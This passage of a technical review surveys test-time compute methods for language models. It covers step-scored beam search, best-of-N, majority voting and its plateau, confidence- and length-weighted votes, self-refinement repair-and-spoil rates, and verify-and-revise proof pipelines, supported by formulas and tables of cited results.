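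Snell and colleagues regard lookahead search as Monte Carlo tree search without the random exploration. They argue that exploration mainly helps train the scorer and is less useful once the scorer is fixed. That is reasonable if the scorer is accurate, but if it is unreliable, returning to a neglected branch can correct an early mistake.

### What the Snell study found

The study first appeared in 2024 and tested PaLM 2-S*, a Google model that predates today's reasoning models, on 500 MATH problems. The team initially trained a scorer on a public set of human labels for the steps in GPT-4's solutions. That scorer was easy to exploit, even with best-of-N, probably because PaLM 2's solutions differ from GPT-4's. The team trained its scorer on PaLM 2's own continuations instead.

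Beam search was the most accurate method with small budgets. Its lead shrank as the budget grew, and with up to 256 solutions per problem it fell behind best-of-N. Lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods with the same budget.

The team also sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved them. On the two easiest levels, beam search became less accurate with more computation. On the next two, it consistently beat best-of-N. Neither method made much progress on the hardest level. Beam search probably got worse on easy problems because the model already solves them often, so a stronger search mostly finds solutions that the scorer rates too highly. On harder problems, the search can steer the model towards correct solutions it rarely writes by itself.

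Choosing the method by problem difficulty nearly matched best-of-N with a quarter of the computation, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. However, the team estimated difficulty from 2,048 solutions per problem, 32 times the budget of 64, and did not count that computation. Choosing by difficulty could save computation if estimating difficulty took little of it, but the procedure as tested did not.

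A separate experiment trained the model to revise its answers, using examples with up to four wrong attempts followed by a correct one. Accuracy kept improving beyond four revisions, and a chain of revisions narrowly beat the same number of independent answers. But the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so the system still had to select an answer from the whole chain, by voting or with a scorer. One long chain worked best on easy problems, while hard problems needed a mix of revisions and independent answers. Choosing the mix by difficulty matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation, again not counting the computation used to estimate difficulty.

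### Can a small model match one 14 times larger?

The study's best-known claim is that a small model with extra test-time compute can outperform a model about 14 times larger. The comparison equalises total computation, including training. Let $X$ be the small model's training computation and $Y$ what it needs to answer each question once over its period of use. A model $M$ times larger, trained on the same data, needs $M(X+Y)$. The small model can therefore multiply its computation per question by

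$$k=M+(M-1)\frac{X}{Y}=M+\frac{3(M-1)}{2R},$$

where $R$ is the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number used in training. The factor 3/2 comes from the study's estimates of 6 operations per parameter for each training token and 4 for each generated token, including the scorer's work.

| $R$ | Small model's computation per question, relative to one of its own answers | Relative to one answer from the larger model |
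|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 258 times | 18 times |
| 0.40 | 63 times | 4.5 times |
| 11 | 16 times | 1.1 times |

The small model generally did better on easy and medium problems when $R$ was low, while the larger model was usually better on hard problems or with heavy use. The larger model gave only one answer per question, so the study does not show that a small model can beat a larger one that also takes several attempts. A user choosing between two trained models gains nothing from the saved training computation, and at $R=0.08$ would use about 18 times as much computation per question with the small one.

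The claim does not require a perfect scorer. When the team reversed 20% of the scorer's judgements at random, the small model still outperformed the larger one on easy and medium problems under light use. Majority voting with the ordinary model generally did worse than the larger model.

### What later work has confirmed

Snell and colleagues report that groups led by Edward Beeching and Runze Liu reproduced the main findings with Llama and Qwen models on other mathematics benchmarks. The best method still depended on the answering model, the scorer and the problem's difficulty.

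Newer evidence also confirms that the scorer's quality matters more than the search procedure. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) ran the same beam search with two scorers on 5,975 questions in mathematics, science, medicine and logic. One scorer was Math-Shepherd's process reward model. The other was perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model that wrote it, so the search favoured the most probable text. A beam width of 1 means no search, and a width of 4 means choosing among up to 16 candidates per step.

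| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Step scores, width 1 | Step scores, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

Step scores helped all three models, even though the scorer was trained only on mathematics. But the baseline was a single answer, so the experiment does not show whether best-of-N would have helped as much with the same compute. The experiment also did not include any long-reasoning models.

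What counts as a step is less clear with reasoning models. They often make a mistake, write "wait" and correct it, so ranking a solution by its weakest step would penalise corrected mistakes. Some newer methods therefore search over other units. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that scores blocks of fixed length, and *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) describes one that chooses words such as "wait" or "alternatively" at paragraph breaks. The Snell results on short solutions may not apply to these methods.

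Reinforcement learning makes a model's solutions less varied, as described earlier, which also leaves a search with fewer distinct alternatives. In *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) added a term to the training objective that rewards exploration. This made solutions more varied and improved results by 1.0–1.3% over the strongest competing methods on three benchmarks.

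### Why step-by-step search goes wrong

Small errors accumulate over many steps. If the search keeps the only correct path with a probability of 95% at each step, that path survives 20 steps only 36% of the time. The odds are better when there are several correct paths, but even a wide beam can lose them all. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a case in which a 20-step search with 512 beams discards every path with the right first choice, and the width needed grows exponentially with the number of steps. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives an example where pruning by the model's own probabilities leaves a constant chance of failure at every budget. Both are worst cases, but best-of-N avoids this kind of loss because it scores only complete solutions.

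Noise in the scores adds to the problem. Dalal and colleagues consider one correct candidate among $n$, whose quality exceeds that of the wrong ones by $\Delta$. Every score has random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best wrong candidate gains about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$ from luck, so it catches up with the correct one at a pool size of

$$\hat n=1+e^{\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

This is fewer than three candidates if $\Delta$ equals $\sigma$ and 91 if $\Delta$ is three times $\sigma$, so a better scorer supports a much wider search. The model understates accuracy because a larger pool usually contains more correct candidates. If their share stayed constant, equal noise would not make accuracy collapse as the pool grew.

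A search can also exploit a step scorer's bias toward certain forms. Snell and colleagues found high-scoring solutions that repeated empty steps or stopped after one or two. This bias may be worse in prose, since *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) reports that step scorers judge the logic of mathematical language better than verbal descriptions. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that a learned step scorer brings back the risk of gaming that automatic checks of final answers had removed.

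Finally, frequent scoring takes a lot of compute. A beam search with 16 candidates per step and up to 24 steps may need 384 scores, compared with 16 for 16 finished answers. In the Dalal experiments, one run on one subject at width 4 took about a week on one A100 graphics processor.

### Choosing where to branch without step scores

A search can also judge a partial solution by finishing it several times and scoring the results. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, choose the opening whose best completion is likely to score highest, which may not be the opening with the highest average. They fit a normal curve to the top scores and predict the best of N completions as

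$$\hat V_N=\hat\mu+\hat\sigma E(N),$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the curve's mean and standard deviation, and $E(N)$ is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the scores from one opening have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, while those from another have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The expected best of 500 is about 8.0 for the first opening and 10.1 for the second, so the search picks the one with the lower average.

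With a budget of 1,000 completions, the method generates eight openings of 100 tokens, completes each 65 times and uses the remaining 480 completions on the most promising one. In a simplified case where openings and completions vary equally, its expected reward is provably at least that of best-of-N with $N^{1.125}$ samples once N is large. For a budget of 1,000, that would be about 2,400 samples.

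In tests on three mathematics contests, the method achieved higher rewards than best-of-N at every budget. The size of the gain is unclear, because the paper gives two best-of-N totals, 247.1 and 337.9, for the same 7-billion-parameter model, contest and budget. The prediction also relies on only the top 10% of scores, or six or seven of the 65 completions. Above all, the tests measured the reward model's scores rather than whether the answers were correct, so part of the gain may be reward hacking.

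Adaptive branching chooses during the search whether to generate a new answer or refine an existing one. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue et al., 2025) applies Monte Carlo tree search to whole answers, so its method needs a reliable scorer for answers but no scores for individual steps. At each point, the method estimates a distribution of likely scores for each option, draws a random score from each distribution and takes the option with the higher draw. An option with few results has a wide distribution, so it still gets tried occasionally.

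On competitive programming problems, the scores came from public tests and the final evaluation used hidden tests. With GPT-4o and up to 128 calls, every version of the method ended ahead of both repeated sampling and a standard tree search with five branches per point. With DeepSeek-V3, a clear advantage appeared only after 64 calls. Results were mostly better on three machine-learning competitions, although one version finished slightly behind repeated sampling on one of them.

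### When step scoring is worth its cost

Step scoring is most useful when the compute budget allows only a few complete solutions, the model solves the problem occasionally but not reliably, and the scorer was trained on solutions similar to those it will judge. Best-of-N is safer for easy problems, large budgets, or models whose solutions differ from the scorer's training data, because it does not discard unfinished solutions.

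Step scoring is promising for tasks that take many actions. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) argues that a single reward at the end often gives tool-using agents too little guidance. If an agent fails after 50 actions, the final reward doesn't show which action caused the failure. Good step scores could, but an individual action is often harder to judge than a line of algebra.

A developer can test a step scorer on a few hundred problems with known answers by comparing beam search at width 2 with a single answer and with best-of-N at the same total compute, including scoring. The gaps between the top scores are also informative, and measuring them requires no answer key. In one subject where perplexity-guided search failed, the top two candidates' scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of selections, so many choices were close to random.

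## Why does majority voting stop improving?

Majority voting returns the most common final answer among N attempts, even if fewer than half agree on it, so it needs no scorer. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 as self-consistency. They reasoned that a hard problem often has several valid routes to its one right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a vote among 40 answers raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, and further samples added little.

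### Two problems with the same success rate

Suppose a model gives the right answer to each of two problems 30% of the time. On problem A, seven different wrong answers each come up 10% of the time. On problem B, one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, and three others make up the remaining 30%. The table gives the approximate chance that a vote returns the right answer, with ties broken at random.

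| Samples | Vote on problem A | Vote on problem B | Average of the two | Coverage on either problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 20 | 76% | 29% | 53% | 99.9% |
| 60 | 96% | 18% | 57% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | over 99% | 11% | 55% | nearly 100% |
| 500 | nearly 100% | 0.4% | 50% | nearly 100% |

As N grows, the share of samples with each answer approaches the model's long-run probability of giving it. The vote therefore settles on the modal answer, the one the model gives most often in the long run. What matters is the margin

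$$\Delta = p(\text{correct answer})-p(\text{most common wrong answer}),$$

which is +0.2 for problem A and −0.1 for problem B. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) shows that the chance of a wrong result falls exponentially with N when the margin is positive, and that the chance of a right one falls exponentially when it is negative. The success rate alone doesn't determine the outcome. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, point out that a log recording only whether each attempt was right generally can't reveal how well voting would have done, because it leaves out which wrong answers agree.

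Across a benchmark, voting accuracy approaches the share of problems whose most common answer is correct, which is 50% if half the problems are like A and half like B. Accuracy peaks at about 57% before falling toward this limit, because the vote settles faster on problems like A, where the margin is larger. Bay and Yearick credit Lingjiao Chen and colleagues with finding such rises and falls in 2024 and tracing them to the mix of easy and hard problems.

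### Evidence from released logs

Bay and Yearick measured the limit by reanalysing answers that other researchers had released. The GSM8K answers come from *Large Language Monkeys* and the MATH-500 answers from a Hugging Face release.

| Benchmark and model | One answer | Voting, after levelling off | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 93% | 97% | 100% |
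| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 27% | 45% | 88% |

The MATH-500 curve was flat by about 64 samples. The 256 answers to a typical problem had only about 13 distinct values, so the model kept repeating the same few mistakes. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. More than half of the 45% that voting solved were therefore problems like A, where the right answer won without a majority because the wrong answers were split among different values.

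Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled 64 answers to each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a hard subset of GPQA. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%, but lowered it on 56.6% of the questions, by as much as 47 points. These results are consistent, since a final accuracy of 37% means that the most common answer was wrong on most questions. Voting lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on 65.7% of the questions, but its single-answer accuracy of 27.3% was barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

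Knowing in advance which questions voting is likely to get right would help. Bahuguna drew eight answers to each question, accepted the most common one if at least six agreed, and otherwise voted with 64. For Qwen, this used 37% fewer samples than always drawing 64, with no change in accuracy. Even on questions where at least three quarters of Qwen's answers agreed, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time.

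Bahuguna's models are small and have no special training in reasoning, but stronger models also repeat their mistakes. Bahuguna cites a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about 90% of financial questions correctly. For 60% of their errors, the models' answers were at least 80% consistent across rewordings of the question.

### A separate limit on benchmark estimates

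Bay and Yearick also describe a limit that has nothing to do with choosing an answer. It concerns how precisely repeated attempts measure a model's average accuracy on a type of problem. Two attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, simply because some problems are easier than others. If the correlation between them is $\rho$, then $n$ attempts at one problem contribute as much information about the average as

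$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

attempts at separate problems. This number can't exceed $1/\rho$. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, $\rho$ is 0.47, so even 10,000 attempts at a problem are worth only about two. A researcher who wants a more precise average should test more problems.

Majority voting levels off because the model's most common answer is wrong on many problems. This would happen even if attempts were perfectly independent, and repeated attempts at a single problem are close to independent, as described earlier. The correlation between attempts comes from differences between problems, so it does not limit the vote on any one problem.

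### How many votes are enough?

The number of votes needed depends on how close the two most common answers are. If $\gamma$ is the gap between their probabilities and $m$ is the number of possible answers, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that

$$P(\text{vote returns the modal answer})\ge 1-(m-1)e^{-N\gamma^2/2}.$$

With eight possible answers, this guarantees 95% reliability after about 250 votes for a gap of 0.2, and after about 25,000 for a gap of 0.02. The bound is conservative, since 60 votes were enough for 96% on problem A. But Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* that, for a gap of $\gamma$, voting does need on the order of $1/\gamma^2$ samples in the worst case, even when the most likely answer is correct. Best-of-N needs only on the order of $1/\gamma$, provided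 its scorer always ranks the right answer first. If the right answer has a probability of 30% and the runner-up 28%, nine samples have a 96% chance of including the right answer, but a vote needs thousands to pick it reliably.

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) used a similar estimate, $4/\gamma^2$, to explain why voting levelled off quickly while coverage kept rising. On questions where the leading answers are nearly tied, the vote keeps shifting long after a benchmark's curve looks flat. Some of these votes shift towards the right answer and others towards a wrong one, so their effects on the average probably largely cancel out.

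Bay and Yearick suggest a budget on the order of the effective number of answers, $1/\sum_a p(a)^2$, where $p(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$. This is a poor guide for single problems because it gives about six samples for problem A and four for problem B, yet the vote on B is still changing after 100. The gap is more informative. A developer can estimate it from a small first batch to predict how quickly the vote will settle, but not whether it will settle on the right answer.

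### Weighting the votes

Giving some votes more weight can change which answer wins. If $\bar w(a)$ is the average weight of samples with answer $a$, a weighted vote converges to the answer with the highest $p(a)\,\bar w(a)$. On problem B, the right answer wins if the average weight of its samples is more than 4/3 that of the leading wrong answer's samples.

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) weights each sampled answer by the model's own confidence in it. In the paper's example, a question has only two possible answers and correct samples count double, so the right answer needs more than a third of the samples to win instead of more than half. The double weight is hypothetical, and the benefit depends on whether the model is more confident when it is right.

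Confidence can improve a vote only if the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong answers to the same question. Bahuguna tested this by measuring how strongly Qwen preferred its chosen answer letter to the next-best letter. Across all questions, 82% of correct samples and 76% of incorrect ones passed a high threshold, but within the same question there was no detectable difference. Even when a sample's answer differed from the leading one, the odds in favour of its chosen letter were typically hundreds of millions to one. The model's reasoning seems to settle the choice before it writes the letter.

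*Joint Consistency* (Yao, Gastpar and colleagues, 2026) compared two established confidence methods with plain voting on AIME 2025, using 64 answers per problem. Self-Certainty gives more weight to answers whose token probabilities are concentrated on few options, and DeepConf uses confidence near the end of the reasoning.

| Answering model | Plain voting | Self-Certainty | DeepConf |
|---|---|---|---|
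| Qwen3-8B | 77.0% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.2% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 83.1% | 83.1% | 83.1% |

Neither method made a meaningful difference. Asking the model to judge the finished answers worked better. In Yao's method, a judge rates each solution and compares pairs of solutions, and the system combines the ratings and comparisons to choose a final answer. When DeepSeek-R1-8B judged its own solutions, accuracy rose to 87.1%, four points above plain voting. When GPT-OSS-20B judged them instead, accuracy rose to 93.5%, but judgements from a different model are an external reward.

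The length of an answer is a cheaper signal. Reasoning models tend to write more when they are wrong, perhaps because they get stuck or because mistakes accumulate. Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning*, therefore weight each vote by

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w_1\ell-w_0}},$$

where $\ell$ is the answer's length in standard deviations above or below the average. With the starting values $w_0=0$ and $w_1=-1$, an answer one standard deviation shorter than average has a weight of 0.73, and one that is equally far above average has 0.27. The method then adjusts the two numbers after each question, treating the plain vote's winner as correct.

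Length weighting raised average accuracy over plain voting in three sets of tests, from 57.1% to 58.9%, from 71.8% to 73.7%, and from 56.7% to 62.4%. The first and last gains are less certain because the team took those voting baselines from other groups' experiments, so differences in prompts or answer extraction could account for part of them. In a further test where the team ran both methods itself, length weighting was also more accurate for both models at every number of votes from three to ten. Discarding long answers altogether is riskier, since taking only the shortest answer reduced accuracy to 50.5% in the first set of tests.

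### Grouping answers and selecting without a vote

Before counting votes, a program has to group equivalent answers. Suppose 15% of samples end in "0.5", another 15% in "1/2", and 20% in the same wrong number. The wrong number wins unless the program counts "0.5" and "1/2" as the same answer. Better grouping can therefore raise the accuracy at which majority voting levels off, although grouping too loosely can merge right answers with wrong ones.

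For programs, a system can group candidates by their outputs, as in the method by Launer and colleagues described earlier. *Test-Time Self-Play* adds a verifier to that method, removing the programs that fail its check before voting among the rest. Prose is harder to group. Parascandolo and colleagues describe clustering solutions with similar meaning, but this needs a separate model to measure similarity. Two legal memos can also have similar wording but reach different conclusions because of one word.

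Where grouping isn't practical, a system can use the model's token probabilities to choose a single answer. Choosing the most confident one can backfire on hard problems. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* examined programming problems that GPT-OSS-120B solved less than 20% of the time. Its wrong programs had a higher average confidence score than its right ones, 9.03 against 8.79. The proposed remedy is to prefer answers with low confidence early on and high confidence at the end:

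$$S=C_{\text{final}}-\alpha C_{\text{initial}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the penalty for early confidence. On the benchmark LiveCodeBench, this selected a correct program for 69.7% of problems, compared with 65.7% for a single answer.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling*, use a similar idea. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so high entropy means uncertainty. Their method finds the stretches of high entropy in each answer and calculates their average position, weighted by length. If a 1,000-token answer has a 100-token stretch centred on token 200 and a 50-token stretch centred on token 800, the average position is

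$$\frac{100\times200+50\times800}{1000\times(100+50)}=0.4.$$

The method selects the answer with the lowest value, meaning the one where the uncertainty came earliest. In the main tests, which used 32 or 64 samples per problem, it beat the average single answer in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, by 5.3 points on average. Zhao and colleagues describe it as comparable to voting overall where voting was also possible. Its main advantage is that it also works for programs and for agents that use tools.

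### Mixing prompts and models

When votes come from different prompts or models, the majority converges to the most common answer in the combined pool. Suppose two prompts each produce the right answer 30% of the time, but the first produces wrong answer X 40% of the time and the second produces wrong answer Y 40% of the time. Voting with either prompt alone selects a wrong answer. If half the samples come from each prompt, X and Y drop to 20% each and the right answer wins. If both prompts produce X 40% of the time, X still wins after mixing.

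Bay and Yearick point to evidence that varied prompts improve best-of-N, but they leave open whether varied prompts or higher temperatures raise the limit of voting. They propose testing this with at least 200 problems and 256 answers per setting.

The results for mixed models look much stronger. Yao and colleagues used four solutions per AIME 2025 problem from each of 58 models. A single random solution was right 70.3% of the time, while a vote among a random tenth of the solutions to each problem, about 23, was right on 94.0% of the problems. But the 70.3% includes many weak models, so this comparison doesn't show whether the mixed vote beats repeated answers from the best of the 58 models.

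Different models also share mistakes. On the financial questions mentioned above, the two models had the same consistent errors 3.5 times as often as expected by chance. Bay and Yearick cite a similar result for nine judge models, whose errors were so correlated that together they were worth only about two independent votes.

### Comparison with other methods that need no external reward

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared voting with more elaborate methods that use only the answering model in *Think Deep, Think Fast*. In one method, best-of-N, the model graded its own answers. In another, it revised an answer repeatedly, and in a third, it combined several proposals into a new answer. They tested these methods on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, drawing up to 100 answers per question from reasoning models and up to 256 from non-reasoning models.

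For two reasoning models, the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 32-billion-parameter Qwen versions of DeepSeek-R1, almost every alternative did worse than voting, although voting was only slightly better than a single answer. Among ordinary models, voting beat most alternatives for Qwen2.5-72B, but repeated revision beat voting on all three benchmarks for Llama-3.3-70B. No method brought Llama-3.3-70B up to the level of its reasoning version, even with a very large compute budget.

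The team ran the revision methods only once because of their cost, and AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better. Best-of-N also relied on one grading prompt, which told the model to be harsh and never award full marks. It did poorly here but might do better with a better way of self-grading.

Later tests only partly support the finding. The tie between voting and the two confidence methods on AIME 2025 fits it, but DeepSeek-R1-8B's four-point gain from judging its own solutions does not. *VERDICT* (2026) compared several methods on six benchmarks that combine text and images. Having the model write a new answer from its candidates scored best on average, ahead of voting. Repeated self-refinement did worse than the unaided model on all six.

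## Can a model correct its own answer without outside feedback?

Self-refinement beats the unaided model in some comparisons and loses to it in others, because revision can make a right answer wrong as well as correct a wrong one. Usually, the same model answers the question, criticises its answer, and then writes a new one with the old answer and the criticism in its prompt. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its name and repeated the criticism and revision up to four times. In one example, the model's first program adds the numbers from 1 to N one by one. The model criticises the program as slow and suggests the formula N(N+1)/2, which the revised program uses.

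### Counting repairs and losses

Let $p$ be the accuracy before revision, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $d$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

$$\Delta=(1-p)\,r-p\,d.$$

If revision corrects a fraction $r=0.2$ of a model's wrong answers and makes a fraction $d=0.05$ of its right answers wrong, accuracy rises by 7.5 points for a model that starts at 50%, stays the same at 80%, and falls by 2.5 points at 90%. The benefit shrinks because a stronger model has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to lose. At 90%, revision raises accuracy only if $r$ is more than nine times $d$.

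Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, reports that on 1,319 GSM8K problems, Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 of its 99 wrong answers and changed 31 of its 1,220 right answers to wrong ones. It ended with four fewer right answers, even though $r$ was 27% and $d$ was only 2.5%. A tight token limit cut off about half of its reasoning, so the rates might differ with a higher limit.

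If the rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy after $t$ rounds is

$$p_t=p^*+(1-r-d)^t\,(p_0-p^*),\qquad p^*=\frac{r}{r+d}.$$

The limit $p^*$ does not depend on the starting accuracy. With the rates above, it is 80%. A model that starts at 50% rises to 57.5%, 63.1% and 67.3% in the first three rounds, while one that starts at 90% falls towards 80%. Accuracy approaches 100% only if revision never changes a right answer to a wrong one.

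In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this formula and tested it on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B. They estimated the two rates from a single round, and the predicted curves closely matched five rounds of actual revision.

Average rates can still mislead over longer runs. Suppose that on half the problems, each round of revision repairs 40% of the wrong answers and spoils none of the right ones. On the other half, it repairs none of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones. If the model starts at 50% on both halves, the average rates in the first round are again 20% and 5%. But accuracy peaks at about 63% after four rounds and then falls back towards 50%, because the model ends up solving all of the first half and none of the second. The good fit over five rounds suggests that real benchmarks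 are rarely this uneven, but it is weak evidence about chains of 50 or 100 rounds.

### The dispute of 2023

Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023) reported an average gain of about 20 points across seven tasks. When GPT-4 revised its replies in a dialogue, evaluators preferred the new reply 74.6% of the time. Its score rose from 15% to 45% on a task that required writing a sentence with up to 30 given concepts. On mathematics, however, no model gained more than 0.2 points. ChatGPT found nothing wrong with 94% of the mathematical answers, so it usually had nothing to revise.

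Later that year, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined why other papers had found large gains on reasoning tasks. In some of those papers, the program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped revising once they matched. The table compares this procedure with revision in which the model itself decided whether to keep its answer.

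| Model and benchmark | Single answer | Revision stopped by the correct answer | Two rounds of revision without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The stopping rule keeps every right answer, so $d$ is zero and accuracy can only rise. Even guessing would look like self-correction under this rule. CommonSenseQA questions have five options each, so picking an untried option at random after each wrong answer would correct half of the errors in two rounds. That would take GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

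Huang and his colleagues found two more flaws in earlier comparisons. First, the methods being compared used different amounts of computation. When both methods used nine responses per problem on GSM8K, debate, in which copies of a model criticise one another's answers, scored 83.0%, while a majority vote among independent answers scored 88.2%. Second, in the task with the 30 concepts, the instructions for revision explained the requirements better than the original prompt had. With a clearer original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

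Neither paper found a real benefit from self-correction in mathematics. The gains in style and dialogue are still valid, because a reply can nearly always be made more engaging and there is no single right answer that a revision could make wrong.

### Reasoning models since 2025

Today's reasoning models often check their work before they answer, which leaves fewer errors for another round of revision to find. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten requirements and counts as solved only if the answer meets all of them. Over five turns of unguided revision, the changes in the models' scores ranged from −2.5 to +2.6 points. GPT-5 went from 27.5% to 29.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 29.5% to 31.3%.

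The same models improved greatly once they knew what was missing. When Lee and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.1 which requirements it had failed, its score rose from 18.7% to 98.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when it had the full checklist but no verdict on its answer. The main obstacle therefore seems to be finding the fault, although these results somewhat exaggerate its importance. Most checklists come from reference answers, so an item can reveal part of the solution. All-or-nothing scoring also gives no credit to revisions that fix only one of two faults.

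When DeepSeek-R1 reviewed its own answer, it mostly confirmed what it had already written, and its reasoning shrank by about 70% after the first turn.

Results vary more among smaller open models. Zhang tested one round of revision in 82 combinations of model and benchmark, and accuracy fell in 39 of them. For 11 models answering yes-or-no questions about a text, all five wordings of the revision request lowered average accuracy. The drop was smallest with a neutral request and larger when the request pressed the model to change its answer.

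One of the largest gains in that study, from 17.4% to 43.0% for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, was probably largely due to poor first answers. The older Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 77% on the same benchmark in the logs that Bay and Yearick analysed. During revision, Llama-3.1-8B also changed 19% of its few correct answers to wrong ones.

In at least one setting, newer models are better at both correcting wrong answers and keeping right ones. *Rethinking Video Agents* (2026) reports that Qwen 3.7 Flash corrected 33.4% of its wrong answers about videos and spoiled 20.6% of its right ones. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figures were 61.0% and 5.2%. If these rates stayed constant over repeated rounds, accuracy would level off at 62% for Qwen and 92% for Gemini. But the agents could ask to see more of the video, so some of the corrections came from new evidence.

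### When checking is easier than solving

Self-correction is most likely to work when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. A standard example is the satisfiability problem (SAT), which asks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. With 50 variables there are about $10^{15}$ combinations, but checking one of them only takes a single pass through the formula. Self-correction is less likely to help with a question about an obscure fact, because a model that recalls the wrong date can only check it against the same faulty memory.

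*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on five models. The table shows results for three of them on SAT and on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. The last two columns are derived from the paper's reported shares of repaired and spoiled answers.

| Model and task | Before | After | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
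|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 78.6% | 92.7% | 68% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, SAT | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH | 39.0% | 42.8% | 11% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3% |

On SAT, revision almost never turned a correct answer into a wrong one, so the models' own checking was close to exact. The models also improved more, on average, on BBEH subtasks whose answers were easier to check, with a correlation of 0.65.

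The gains on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, are harder to interpret. DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 13.5% to 20.0% on its multiple-choice questions, but it switched away from 63% of the answers it had first gotten right. When a model starts that low, merely switching away from a tempting wrong option can raise its score. Stav and colleagues also did not compare revision with voting, so it is unclear, even for the SAT, whether several fresh attempts would have done as well with the same computation.

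### Verify-and-revise pipelines for Olympiad problems

A written proof exposes every step to inspection, which makes mathematics competitions with full proofs a promising case. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built such a system from prompts alone, with no web search, code or other tools. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a proof and then reviews and improves it once.
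2. A second prompt makes the same model act as a strict grader. It must list every problem without trying to fix any, and classify each as a critical error or a gap in the justification.
3. The model can review this list and remove false alarms.
4. It revises the proof, and the grading starts again.
5. The system accepts a proof that passes five gradings and gives up if serious faults persist.

The pipeline solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. In an independent evaluation, the same models had scored between 21.4% and 38.1% when each picked the best of its own 32 attempts. The pipeline also raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 57.7% to 94.5% on a university competition held after the pipeline's release.

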